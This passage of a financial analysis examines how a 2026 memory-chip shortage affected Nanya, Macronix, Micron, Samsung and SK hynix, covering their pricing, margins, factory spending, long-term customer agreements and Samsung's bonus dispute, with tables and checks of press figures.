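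The building and its equipment will cost nearly NT$480 billion. The share placement covers about a sixth of that, and five or six quarters of profit at the third quarter's rate would cover all of it. Nanya has accordingly raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to NT$69.7 billion (Han, 2026, *Nanya Technology raises 2026 capex 34% to accelerate Fab 5A build-out*). Spending could reach NT$200 billion in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Nanya lifts long-term capacity to 50%, eyes 4x capex in 2027*).

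Fab 5A will also make Nanya's costs harder to bear in a downturn. Spreading the NT$480 billion evenly over ten years would add NT$12 billion to costs each quarter, compared with a total cost of goods sold of NT$19.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nanya could easily cover that at 2026 prices, but would struggle to at the prices of mid-2025, when it was already selling chips for less than they cost to make.

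Lee said customers had already claimed most of the added capacity, and that some wanted to buy shares to secure it. Long-term agreements of three months to three years covered 50–70% of Nanya's business in October. Many customers on three-month contracts were asking for three years or more. A three-year contract signed in late 2026 would end in 2029, before the factory reaches its full size.

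## Macronix: a return to profit in low-capacity flash

Macronix makes flash memory in its own factories and, like Nanya, gained when larger rivals dropped an older product. Its NT$1.78 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 was the smallest among the five Taiwanese firms in the late-April reports, although it had more revenue than Apacer or Team Group. It had lost money for two and a half years before that quarter.

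### What Macronix sells

NOR flash brought in 58% of Macronix's first-quarter revenue and NAND 30%, according to TrendForce's *Macronix NAND Sales Jump 382% YoY on Samsung's MLC Exit* (2026). Another 8% came from ROM chips, which have permanent contents and which Macronix sells for game consoles, and 4% came from making chips for other firms. Taipei Times calls Macronix the world's biggest supplier of NOR flash.

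Macronix's NAND is mostly two older kinds, SLC (single-level cell), which stores one bit per cell, and MLC (multi-level cell), which stores two. A cell that stores n bits needs 2ⁿ distinguishable levels of charge, so SLC needs two levels and MLC four, while the newer TLC needs eight and QLC sixteen. Having fewer levels leaves wider gaps between them, so a cell can lose more charge before the chip misreads it. MLC therefore keeps data longer and survives more rewriting than TLC or QLC, but it stores less data per cell.

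Macronix also sells eMMC (embedded multimedia card), which packages NAND with a controller, a small processor that corrects errors and spreads writes evenly across the cells. A device maker can solder the package to a circuit board and use it as a simple drive. Macronix concentrates on capacities between 4 and 32 gigabytes, according to *記憶體缺貨潮延續？* (黃, 2026). Some English reports give the figures in gigabits, which would be an eighth as much, but gigabytes are more likely because firms normally sell eMMC in these sizes. Micron's 122-terabyte SSD holds almost 4,000 times as much as a 32-gigabyte eMMC.

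### How the large makers left

TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026) reports that Samsung, then the largest supplier of MLC NAND, announced in March 2025 that it would end production, with final shipments in June 2026. Kioxia, SK hynix and Micron kept making some, mainly for existing customers. Samsung's exit was the main reason TrendForce expected MLC capacity to fall by 41.7% in 2026. Factories, carmakers, and makers of medical devices and networking equipment still wanted MLC because they need durable parts and years of guaranteed supply.

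MLC earns less per unit than other NAND, so the large makers preferred to invest in TLC, QLC and DRAM. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026) relays a report that Samsung would convert its last line for 2D NAND, the older type with a single layer of cells, to the late stages of DRAM production. The DRAM shortage thus helped remove Macronix's largest competitor in MLC.

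Analysts cited by TechNews said that Kioxia and Micron were also gradually leaving SLC. The evidence for this is weaker than for Samsung's exit from MLC, which came with an announcement and a final shipping date.

Samsung's line could process 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Macronix was aiming for a little over 10,000 wafers of NAND a month, according to DIGITIMES's *Macronix restarts NT$22B capex to boost MLC eMMC and NOR flash output*. That could replace only about a tenth of Samsung's capacity, wafer for wafer. Macronix can narrow the gap somewhat with 3D NAND, which stacks cells in layers to fit more bits on each wafer.

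By May, the spot price of a 64-gigabit (8-gigabyte) MLC chip had risen more than 300% since the end of 2025, to between $20 and $28, according to a Chosun Ilbo report cited by TrendForce. TweakTown's headline, *MLC NAND prices have tripled as Samsung shuts its last 2D NAND*, understates the rise, because a 300% increase quadruples a price.

### Monthly price talks and a late profit

Macronix raised its prices for NOR and SLC NAND and began negotiating them monthly. If the market price starts at 100 and rises 20% a month, a seller that fixes its price for the quarter collects 100 each month, while one that renegotiates monthly collects 100, 120 and 144, or 21% more on average. If the market price falls 20% a month, the seller that renegotiates monthly collects 19% less.

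Macronix earned most of the quarter's profit in March. Han and Li report a January profit before tax of NT$304 million in *Macronix January profit surges 195%; OSE, Walton earnings rise*. Macronix disclosed March's profit of NT$1,420 million in a stock exchange filing, which appears in Washinmura's *【Macronix】Announcement of stock price fluctuation reaching the standard for public disclosure* (2026). The total for the quarter was NT$2,066 million, which leaves about NT$342 million for February. Profit before tax was 32% of revenue in March, compared with 11% in the first two months. Monthly pricing probably contributed to the increase, but March was also a full working month after the Lunar New Year holidays. Macronix's accountants had not reviewed the monthly figures.

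First-quarter revenue was NT$10.47 billion, up 35% from the previous quarter and 71% from a year earlier. Gross margin rose 16.6 percentage points from the previous quarter, to 40.8%. The cost of goods sold rose only about 6% over the same period, so about NT$87 of every extra NT$100 in revenue became gross profit.

If the cost of each chip stayed the same, that rise in margin implies Macronix's average price went up about 28%, far less than the 85–90% that TrendForce forecast for NAND contract prices in general. Most of Macronix's revenue came from NOR, and its largest price increases were still to come. Analysts expected its contract prices for NOR and SLC NAND to nearly double in the second quarter.

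NAND revenue rose 382% year on year, from about NT$0.65 billion to NT$3.1 billion, and accounted for over half of the company's growth. eMMC revenue rose nearly 40-fold, but from a small base, as Macronix had barely started selling eMMC a year earlier. Even if eMMC had made up all of Macronix's NAND revenue in early 2026, eMMC revenue a year earlier would have been only about NT$80 million.

### A profit compared with a loss

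Macronix lost NT$3.305 billion in 2025 on revenue of NT$28.88 billion, according to Washinmura's *Macronix International Co., Ltd. (2337) Reports Q4 2025 Financial Results* (2025). Washinmura labels these as fourth-quarter figures, but the loss per share of NT$1.77 matches DIGITIMES's full-year figure. Because of that loss, any first-quarter profit would have made it true that Macronix earned more in the quarter than in all of 2025. First-quarter revenue was only 36% of the 2025 total.

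Macronix's first-quarter profit was smaller than its losses over the previous three quarters, so it lost NT$659 million over the four quarters to March 2026. Its filing also lists a 303% increase in first-quarter profit. Like Nanya's 1,443% increase, this is measured from a loss, in Macronix's case about NT$0.87 billion, so it does not mean that profit quadrupled.

Earlier quarters make a better comparison. The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Taipei Times, and those for the first quarter of 2025 are estimates based on later growth rates.

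| Quarter | Gross margin | Net profit (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 48.3% | 2,930 |
| Q4 2022 | 34.1% | 605 |
| Q1 2023 | 25.1% | −355 |
| Q1 2025 | about 18% | about −870 |
| Q2 2025 | 15.6% | −1,280 |
| Q3 2025 | 13.5% | −862 |
| Q4 2025 | 24.2% | −294 |
| Q1 2026 | 40.8% | 1,779 |

Macronix earned more in the first quarter of 2022, NT$2.93 billion at a higher gross margin, so its profit in the first quarter of 2026 was not a record. Revenue was not a record either, although Mujtaba reported in April that it was. Macronix's revenue in 2021 was NT$50.5 billion, an average of NT$12.6 billion a quarter, according to 鉅亨網's *【旺宏法說會 AI 摘要】2026/10/27* (2026), a machine-made summary of the company's October investor conference.

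The quarter was still a recovery, as it followed ten straight quarterly losses. Han reported in *MXIC chair vows comeback after ninth straight quarterly loss* that the chairman, Miin Wu, had apologised to investors after the ninth, in the third quarter of 2025.

### Records in the second and third quarters

*旺宏Q2毛利率64.4％、獲利季增3.35倍 同創新高* (林, 2026) reported that Macronix had the highest quarterly profit and gross margin in its history in the second quarter. *前三季賺逾一股本！旺宏第三季EPS 5.52元創新高 NAND營收占比超車NOR* (黃, 2026) reported that both rose again in the third quarter. The product revenues in the table are calculated from each product's share of sales.

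| NT$ billion, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.5 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| NOR revenue | 6.1 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| NAND revenue, including eMMC | 3.1 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| Cost of goods sold | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Gross margin | 40.8% | 64.4% | 70.5% |
| Running costs | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Operating profit | 1.9 | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Net profit | 1.8 | 7.7 | 11.0 |

Revenue in the third quarter was 2.3 times that of the first, while the cost of goods sold rose only 15%. Running costs grew faster because Macronix's charter requires it to pay 15% of profits to employees. Those payments could account for nearly all of the NT$1.8 billion increase in running costs.

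Inventory gains contributed much less to profit at Macronix than at ADATA. Macronix wrote down unsold chips during the slump, and when it sells them for more than their reduced value, it books the difference as a gain. These gains came to about NT$75 million in the third quarter, less than half a per cent of gross profit.

NAND overtook NOR in the third quarter, making up 47% of revenue to NOR's 46%, and eMMC made up 53% of NAND revenue. More than half of NAND sales went to communications equipment. Computing, which includes data centres, was the largest market for NOR, with 47%. Data centres were moving from 512-megabit NOR chips to chips of one or two gigabits, and Macronix supplied them first, which left less for its other customers.

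NOR revenue rose 21% in the third quarter even though bit shipments fell about 12%, so the average price per bit rose by about 38%. Wu attributed the lower shipments to moving factory capacity from NOR to NAND, and the 39% rise in NAND revenue fits that explanation. Early in the year, DIGITIMES had reported that Macronix had no plans for such a shift, but the same article described a plan to split the main factory about evenly between the two products.

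### A factory that is already full

In April, TrendForce relayed a report that Macronix's capacity was effectively limited to about 25,000 wafers a month. Making a chip takes five to six months, so even a change of product takes about half a year to reach customers.

During the pandemic, Macronix's board approved about NT$40 billion of investment, and the company spent about NT$18 billion of it on buildings and facilities before pausing in the downturn. It resumed the program in 2026, with the remaining NT$22 billion going mainly to eMMC, and aimed to raise its main factory's output from 20,000 wafers a month to more than 30,000. The cleanrooms were ready, but equipment was scarce because TSMC and other chip manufacturers were also building factories. In April, Wu expected most of the machines to arrive only in the first half of 2027.

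At the time, Wu also had no plans to spend more than the NT$22 billion. Han (2026) reported in *Macronix sees 80% gross margin within reach* that the board added NT$15.8 billion three months later. The first phase should start mass production in the second half of 2027, and the second probably in 2028. Macronix held NT$29.6 billion in cash at the end of September, more than three-quarters of the plan's total cost.

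None of the new capacity is for NOR. Han (2026) reports in *Macronix halts NOR expansion, phases out ROM* that Macronix will also phase out the ROM chips it makes for game consoles. The company is therefore putting most of its new money into a product it had hardly sold before 2025.

Until the new machines are running, profit can grow only through higher prices or a more profitable mix of products. In July Macronix considered a gross margin of 80% within reach. Reaching it from the third quarter's 70.5% would take a further price rise of about 48% if costs stayed the same.

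TrendForce expects NAND prices to be falling by the time the extra capacity arrives. Prices for low-capacity NAND could hold up better because so few firms still make it, but TrendForce warned in January that a general NAND downturn or customers switching to improved TLC could lower MLC prices. Wu acknowledged in October that Macronix could not supply everyone and that customers would look for other sources.

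A fall in prices would quickly affect Macronix because, unlike Nanya, it had signed no long-term agreements as of October. Wu said the company would sign only contracts that were fair to both sides, and in July Macronix had warned that long-term agreements could make the next downturn worse.

*Macronix sees new memory strategy emerging within 6 months* (Han, 2026) reported in November that Wu expected the shortage to last through 2030 and prices to hold. Wu has been too optimistic before. Taipei Times reported that in October 2021 Wu told investors the supply crunch would last through 2022 and rejected some analysts' view that prices would dip. Macronix's gross margin fell by 14 percentage points between the first and last quarters of 2022, and the company made a loss the next quarter. The large makers have since left much of this market, so Wu has a better argument now than in 2021, but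 is forecasting four years ahead instead of one. Wu also said that Macronix was considering an acquisition or a partnership and might have a new strategy within six months.

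## Micron: the record quarter reported in March 2026

Micron's fiscal second quarter ended on 26 February 2026, so it includes December 2025 and leaves out March. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $23.86 billion, up from $13.64 billion in the previous quarter and $8.05 billion a year earlier. Gross margin was 74.4% and net income $13.79 billion. (The 75% margin that Micron quotes to investors leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares.)

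Micron earned $8.54 billion in all of fiscal 2025, according to AP's *Micron* (2025), and 61% more than that in this one quarter. Fiscal 2025 ended in August, before memory prices rose sharply, so the four quarters just before the record one are a stricter comparison. The record quarter's profit was still 16% higher than their combined $11.9 billion. Micron earned $1.58 billion in the first of those quarters, $1.89 billion in the second, $3.20 billion in the third (Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth*, 2025) and $5.24 billion in the fourth (Micron, 2025).

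The comparison with calendar 2025 is less certain because it requires replacing December 2024 with December 2025. Micron's profit for calendar 2025 was about $13.1 billion if it earned no more in December 2025 than in an average month of the autumn quarter, and about $16 billion if it earned a third of the record quarter's profit that month. Revenue in the record quarter was only 64% of the fiscal 2025 total.

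### How $10 billion of extra revenue became profit

| $ billion | Quarter to Feb 2025 | Quarter to Nov 2025 | Quarter to Feb 2026 | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.05 | 13.64 | 23.86 | +10.22 |
| Cost of goods sold | 5.09 | 6.00 | 6.11 | +0.11 |
| Gross profit | 2.96 | 7.65 | 17.76 | +10.11 |
| Gross margin | 36.8% | 56.0% | 74.4% | +18.4 points |
| Running costs | 1.19 | 1.51 | 1.62 | +0.11 |
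| Operating profit | 1.77 | 6.14 | 16.14 | +10.00 |
| Tax | 0.18 | 0.83 | 2.37 | +1.54 |
| Net income | 1.58 | 5.24 | 13.79 | +8.55 |

Micron's revenue rose by $10.22 billion from the previous quarter, while its cost of goods sold rose by $0.11 billion, so about 99% of the added revenue became gross profit. About 98% became operating profit, almost the same share as at Nanya. Tax was 14.7% of pre-tax profit, up from 10.1% a year earlier, mainly because a new 15% minimum tax in Singapore cancels most of the incentives Micron had there.

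Micron's quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission separates price from volume. Average prices rose by a mid-60s percentage for DRAM and a high-70s percentage for NAND, partly because Micron sold more of its expensive products. Bit shipments rose by a mid-single-digit percentage for DRAM and a low-single-digit percentage for NAND. At the old prices, the extra bits would have brought in roughly $0.6 billion, so higher prices brought in more than nine-tenths of the added revenue.

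Volume mattered more over the full year. Micron shipped about 45% more DRAM bits and 30% more NAND bits than in early 2025, while its cost of goods sold rose 20%. Its cost per bit therefore fell roughly 15%, which helped the gross margin double.

Micron's DRAM prices still rose less than the roughly 83% that TrendForce's index implies when adjusted to Micron's fiscal calendar. HBM alone could explain the gap if its price stayed the same and it had made up about a fifth of Micron's DRAM revenue in the previous quarter. Other agreements signed before the steepest price increases probably contributed too.

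Micron had not yet collected some of its profit in cash. Customers owed it $17.3 billion at the end of February, $7.1 billion more than three months earlier, and operating cash flow was $11.9 billion, less than net income. Unlike ADATA, Micron did not tie up cash in restocking, and its inventory was nearly unchanged at $8.3 billion.

### Why phones and PCs earned more than the cloud

Micron has four business units. Cloud Memory sells HBM, and it sells other memory to the largest cloud companies. Core Data Center sells memory to other server customers and SSDs to all data centres. Mobile and Client covers phones and PCs, and Automotive and Embedded covers cars, factory equipment and consumer devices.

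| Unit | Revenue, Feb 2025 ($ billion) | Revenue, Nov 2025 | Revenue, Feb 2026 | Gross margin, Feb 2025 | Gross margin, Nov 2025 | Gross margin, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 2.95 | 5.28 | 7.75 | 55% | 66% | 74% |
| Core Data Center | 1.83 | 2.38 | 5.69 | 47% | 51% | 74% |
| Mobile and Client | 2.24 | 4.26 | 7.71 | 15% | 54% | 79% |
| Automotive and Embedded | 1.03 | 1.72 | 2.71 | 21% | 45% | 68% |

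Micron's phone and PC unit had the highest gross margin of its four units, at 79%, up from 15% a year earlier. Cloud memory's margin was 74%. The phone and PC unit's operating profit rose over the year from $16 million to $5.84 billion, more than a third of Micron's total.

Revenue from Micron's phone and PC unit rose 81% from the previous quarter, even though the unit shipped fewer bits. Each unit's cost of goods sold, calculated by multiplying its revenue by the share that went on costs, gives a rough idea of where the chips went instead. It fell by about 17% in phones and PCs and 8% in cars and embedded devices, but rose by 27% in Core Data Center and 12% in Cloud Memory. Cost is an imperfect guide to volume, especially for HBM, which costs more per bit. But if the cost per bit of phone and PC memory stayed the same, shipments fell by about a sixth and the average price more than doubled,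 in line with TrendForce's forecast for PC DRAM.

This affects even laptops without AI features, because their memory comes from the same factories as server memory. Suppose a wafer of DRAM brings in 100 as either laptop or server memory, and cloud companies then offer 200. The memory maker shifts wafers to server memory until laptop memory is so scarce that laptop makers also offer about 200. Laptop makers end up with fewer chips at twice the price. Because a wafer costs the same to process as before, the memory maker's profit rises as much on laptop memory as on server memory.

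Phone and PC memory could even become more profitable than cloud memory, because cloud memory includes HBM, which was still selling at prices agreed well in advance.

AI features increased phone makers' own demand for memory. Micron told investors that nearly 80% of flagship phones shipped in late 2025 had at least 12 gigabytes of DRAM, up from under 20% a year earlier. But this is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher margins, since Micron expected phone and PC sales to fall in 2026, and its margins on memory for cars and embedded devices rose almost as much.

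At these margins, Micron had little reason to stop supplying phone and PC makers. Sadana told analysts in June that almost 40% of revenue came from business outside data centres and that the company liked this diversity, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, a machine transcript. Micron also aims to keep its share of the HBM market close to its share of the whole DRAM market. A larger share of HBM would take wafers from its other customers.

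### Five-year agreements with customers

Micron wanted committed buyers before it spent tens of billions of dollars on factories, and its customers wanted guaranteed supply. In March it announced its first five-year "strategic customer agreement", and by 24 June it had signed 16. Its executives explained the terms on an earnings call, transcribed in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

The agreements are take-or-pay contracts, so a customer must buy a set volume or pay for it anyway. Most run from 2026 to the end of 2030, though automotive customers usually signed for three years. Four of the customers are very large, three are medium-sized, and the other nine are smaller companies in the car industry. The 16 agreements cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the period.

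The agreements fix volumes, but most prices reset to the market each quarter, within a floor and a ceiling, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. In the largest agreements, the ceiling for existing products is generally the market price in the second calendar quarter of 2026. Micron and its customers will negotiate higher prices for new products later. Micron did not disclose the floor, but said it would give a gross margin well above that of the best quarter in any past cycle. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts that earlier peak in the low 60s, in percent. A few agreements, which account for a modest part of the revenue, have fixed prices or no price limits.

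These terms give a rough idea of how far prices could fall before reaching the floor. Micron's gross margin in the quarter to May was about 85%, so a chip sold at a ceiling price of 100 would cost about 15 to make. A floor of 40 would give a margin of 62.5%, close to the old peak, and a floor of 50 would give 70%. On the call, Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that a margin at the old peak implied about $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module that was selling for $1,500. Sanjay Mehrotra replied that margins at the floor would be well above that peak, but gave no prices.

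So prices could probably fall by about half before reaching the floor. If they fell from 100 to 50, Micron would still have a 70% margin, but its gross profit on each chip would drop from 85 to 35.

Fourteen of the 16 agreements come to about $100 billion of revenue at minimum volumes and prices. S&P Global (2026) describes this as the minimum that Micron could enforce. It is about $5.6 billion a quarter over four and a half years, while Micron was forecasting $50 billion for the next quarter. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, raised this gap on the call. Mehrotra answered that the agreements covered about a quarter of Micron's revenue and that actual sales would be much higher than the minimum.

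Customers also agreed to put up $22 billion, about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (guarantees from banks). Lichtenberg writes that Micron had already collected this money and that customers who back out will not get it back. But Mark Murphy, Micron's chief financial officer, said on the call that Micron had received only about half a billion dollars by the end of May and expected about $10 billion more in the following quarter. When an analyst asked what the deposits were for, Murphy called them a sign of commitment and did not explain what would happen if a customer broke its contract.

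Through the deposits, customers are in effect lending Micron money while it builds the factories that will supply them, rather than paying for chips in advance. Micron can use the cash freely until it returns it, mostly in the second half of each agreement.

The price ceiling soon became valuable to customers. If TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast is right, conventional DRAM will cost about 30% more than in the second quarter, and a customer with the ceiling price will pay about 23% less than the market price. Micron expects fixed prices or ceilings near the second-quarter level to apply to about 40% of its revenue once all the planned agreements are in place. Lichtenberg quotes Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley on "some sentiment that the company is capping prices".

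Micron kept signing agreements and had 26 by the end of September, with a minimum value of about $150 billion, according to *美光电话会* (鲍奕龙, 2026). Customers' deposits and guarantees had grown to $32 billion. Some contracts now run to 2031, though no slump has yet tested these agreements. Customers had already committed to buying more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most negotiations were about 2028.

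### The factory plan

Micron estimated in March that it would spend more than $25 billion on factories and equipment in fiscal 2026, after subtracting government incentives. Analysts had expected $22.4 billion, and Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that the spending plan overshadowed an otherwise upbeat forecast. Bloomberg also wrote that total spending would rise by more than $10 billion in 2027, but Micron said that construction spending alone would rise by that much and that equipment spending would also increase.

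In June, Micron raised its spending forecast for fiscal 2026 to about $27 billion. In September, it planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, so the year's total should exceed $50 billion.

| Site | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore packaging plant | HBM | First half of 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Meaningful shipments from mid-2027 |
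| Idaho, first factory | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Singapore, new factory | NAND | First wafers in the second half of 2028 |
| Idaho, second factory | DRAM | Late 2028 |
| New York, first factory | DRAM | 2030 |

The date for Tongluo is about a quarter earlier than the one Micron gave in March. The company has also begun building a second cleanroom there, about the same size as the first. Chips from Idaho will reach customers later than the site's date suggests, because the first wafers still have to be tested, packaged and approved by customers. Murphy expected extra volume to become significant from mid-2027 and to grow in 2028.

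Micron can receive up to $6.4 billion in federal grants for its factories in Idaho, New York and Virginia, as well as a federal tax credit worth 35% of qualifying investment. New York State has offered up to $5.5 billion more over at least 20 years, under terms that are not yet binding. The New York site could eventually have four factories.

Micron has also started making DDR4 on a newer process at its Virginia factory for automotive, industrial, medical, aerospace and defence customers. It has therefore not withdrawn from DDR4 completely, although this output will not help makers of cheap consumer devices much.

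Micron expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to rise from the mid-2026 level, because new factories are expensive to start up and newer products are harder to make.

### Results since March and the latest forecast

In March, almost three weeks into its third quarter, Micron forecast revenue of $33.5 billion for the quarter. Micron (2026) later reported $41.46 billion, 24% more, so even a seller negotiating the contracts had badly underestimated its revenue. Its June forecast of $50 billion for the fourth quarter was closer to the actual figure, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026) put at $54.23 billion, up 379% from a year earlier.

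The table uses gross margin excluding share-based pay. Fourth-quarter operating profit comes from 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026), and net income from dpa-AFX's *Micron Technology Profit Climbs In Q4* (2026). The last column is the midpoint of Micron's forecast.

| $ billion | Quarter to Feb 2026 | Quarter to May 2026 | Quarter to early Sept 2026 | Quarter to early Dec 2026 (forecast) |
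|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks in the quarter | 13 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Revenue | 23.86 | 41.46 | 54.23 | 61.5 |
| Revenue per week | 1.84 | 3.19 | 3.87 | 4.73 |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 86.25% |
| Operating profit | 16.14 | 33.32 | 43.75 | – |
| Net income | 13.79 | 28.24 | 37.70 | – |

The third quarter was much like the second. DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the low 60s and NAND prices by one in the mid-80s, while shipments grew by a few per cent. About 98% of the added revenue became gross profit.

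Revenue growth then seems to slow, from 74% in the third quarter to 31% in the fourth and a forecast 13% in the next. But the fourth quarter has an extra week, which raises its growth rate and lowers the next quarter's. Revenue per week rose about 21% in the fourth quarter and is forecast to rise about 22% in the next, so growth should stay roughly steady between those two quarters.

Gross margin has little room left to rise. If costs stay the same, a 20% price increase would lift a 56% margin to 63%, but an 87% margin only to 89%. Higher running costs also held back profit in the fourth quarter. By subtraction, they came to about $3.3 billion, nearly twice the previous quarter's $1.74 billion. The extra week explains only a small part of the increase. Bonuses may explain more, since performance-related pay had already raised running costs in the third quarter.

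The business units had begun to grow at different rates. In the fourth quarter, weekly revenue grew by about 45% in Core Data Center and 37% in Automotive and Embedded, but by only 10% in Cloud Memory and 6% in phones and PCs. The weak growth in phones and PCs fits TrendForce's report that phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. Fixed HBM prices and the new ceilings probably held back revenue in Cloud Memory.

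In fiscal 2026, Micron earned $84.97 billion, about ten times as much as in fiscal 2025, on revenue 3.6 times as large. It plans to increase its share buybacks from 9 December 2026, the second anniversary of its grant agreements with the American government, and to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time.

Micron forecast revenue of $60–63 billion for the quarter to early December, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Forecasts $61.5 Billion in Fiscal Q1 2027 Revenue* (2026). Murphy said gross margin in that quarter would be the lowest of fiscal 2027. HBM is one reason to expect margins to improve after that. 박 reports that Micron has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices, which should narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

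## Samsung and SK hynix: the largest profits

SK hynix and Samsung published their first-quarter results on 23 and 30 April 2026, within a week of ADATA's. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 52.58 trillion won and operating profit of 37.61 trillion won ($25.42 billion, as converted by The Korea Times, 2026). Samsung (2026) reported revenue of 81.7 trillion won for its chip division and operating profit of 53.7 trillion won (about $36.3 billion at the same exchange rate).

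The table uses operating profit because Samsung's net income also covers phones, televisions and screens.

| Quarter to March 2026 (Micron: to February) | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's chip division | 55.2 | 36.3 | 66% |
| SK hynix | 35.5 | 25.4 | 72% |
| Micron | 23.9 | 16.1 | 68% |
| Nanya | 1.56 | 0.95 | 61% |
| ADATA | 0.83 | 0.39 | 47% |

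Samsung's chip division earned about as much in a day as ADATA earned in the whole quarter, and SK hynix earned that much in about a day and a half.

SK hynix made an operating profit of about 47.2 trillion won in 2025, and its record quarter brought in 80% of that amount. Samsung's chip division earned 23% more in the quarter than the roughly 43.6 trillion won the entire Samsung group earned in 2025. That group total is a sum of quarterly figures from two sources. The growth rates in Digital Today (2026) imply 6.7 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.1 trillion in the fourth. Quartr's *Samsung Electronics (005930) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives 12.2 trillion for the third quarter and implies 4.7 trillion for the second.

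SK hynix's first-quarter operating profit did not exceed its total for all of 2025 because that had already been a very good year for the company. Its operating profit was five times as large as in early 2025, while the Samsung group's was 8.6 times as large, partly because Samsung had earned less in early 2025.

SK hynix's after-tax net profit was 40.35 trillion won, more than its operating profit. Chip sales alone can't produce that result, so a large part of the net profit must have come from other items, probably including its investment in the NAND maker Kioxia. Operating profit therefore better shows how much SK hynix gained from the shortage.

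### Why the HBM specialist grew more slowly

Despite SK hynix's lead in HBM, its DRAM revenue grew the slowest of the three largest makers. It rose 62.5% to $28.0 billion, while Samsung's rose 93.4% to $37.3 billion. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Retains Global DRAM No. 1 Spot in Q1* (2026) reports that Samsung's lead in market share widened from 3.9 to 9.7 percentage points. If SK hynix's DRAM revenue had grown as fast as Samsung's, it would have been $5.3 billion higher.

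TrendForce attributes the difference partly to a fall in HBM contract prices. These can move in the opposite direction to conventional DRAM prices because buyers and sellers agree them much earlier. A chip designer builds each AI processor around a particular generation of HBM, and the memory maker has to start its wafers months before delivery, so both want to settle price and volume in advance. Much of the HBM sold in early 2026 was therefore priced in 2025, before the steepest rises in conventional DRAM prices. Samsung was trying to catch up in HBM at the time, which probably helped buyers negotiate lower prices.

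The early agreements protected SK hynix from falling prices but cost it money when prices rose. If DDR5 prices rose as much as conventional contract prices overall after mid-2025 and HBM prices held steady, a wafer of HBM went from earning about a third more than a wafer of DDR5 to earning slightly less than half as much.

SK hynix's revenue growth also gives a rough estimate of how much HBM it sold, assuming it shipped the same mix as in the previous quarter and its conventional DRAM prices rose 95%. If HBM prices were flat, HBM would have made up 34% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter and 21% in the first. If HBM prices fell 20%, the shares would have been 28% and 14%. Other agreements signed early could account for some of the slower growth, in which case SK hynix sold less HBM than these estimates.

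Samsung depended much less on HBM. *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026) puts its first-quarter HBM revenue at 3.3 trillion won, only 6% of its DRAM revenue of 52.1 trillion. Analysts had expected about 9% more HBM revenue and were disappointed. But selling less HBM left Samsung with more ordinary DRAM to sell at the new prices. Its managers told analysts that ordinary DRAM had better margins than HBM for the time being, and that they expected the gap to narrow in 2027.

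SK hynix had an operating margin of 72%, six points above that of Samsung's chip division and well above the 58% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for other firms. The comparison with Samsung is a little unfair, because Samsung's chip division also designs processors and manufactures chips for other companies. Memory brought in 74.8 trillion won of the division's 81.7 trillion won in revenue. If the other businesses broke even, Samsung's memory margin was also 72%, and if they lost money, it was higher.

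TrendForce's explanation fits the change in margins better than their level. SK hynix's margin was already 58% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so it rose by about 13 points. (The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook* states that the margin nearly doubled, but only the profit did.) Samsung's chip division had revenue of about 44 trillion won that quarter. Unless the rest of the group lost money, the division earned at most 20.1 trillion won, so its margin was at most 46% and then rose by at least 20 points.

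HBM had made SK hynix unusually profitable before the shortage of ordinary DRAM became severe, and Samsung then caught up. SK hynix still earned a lot from ordinary memory. Its revenue rose by 19.7 trillion won from the previous quarter while its costs rose by only 1.3 trillion, so 93% of the extra revenue became operating profit.

### The fight over Samsung's bonuses

Samsung's workers wanted a bigger share of the profit and had a benchmark in SK hynix, which had agreed to pay employees 10% of its operating profit for ten years, with no limit on individual bonuses, according to heise's *Samsung*. All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* (2026) reported that the average SK hynix employee could receive 700 million won in the following year, or about $473,000 at the April exchange rate. For a workforce of about 35,000, that adds up to 24.5 trillion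 won, or 10% of a profit of 245 trillion won. SK hynix earned about 181 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, so the bonus estimate is realistic and may be low.

Samsung capped bonuses at half of an employee's annual salary. Its largest union wanted the company to remove the cap and set aside 15% of annual operating profit for bonuses, according to Engadget's *Samsung faces strike from nearly 48,000 union workers*. Management first offered 10%, then 13% for one year, but wanted to postpone a permanent rule. The talks broke down over whether to write the payment into the collective agreement.

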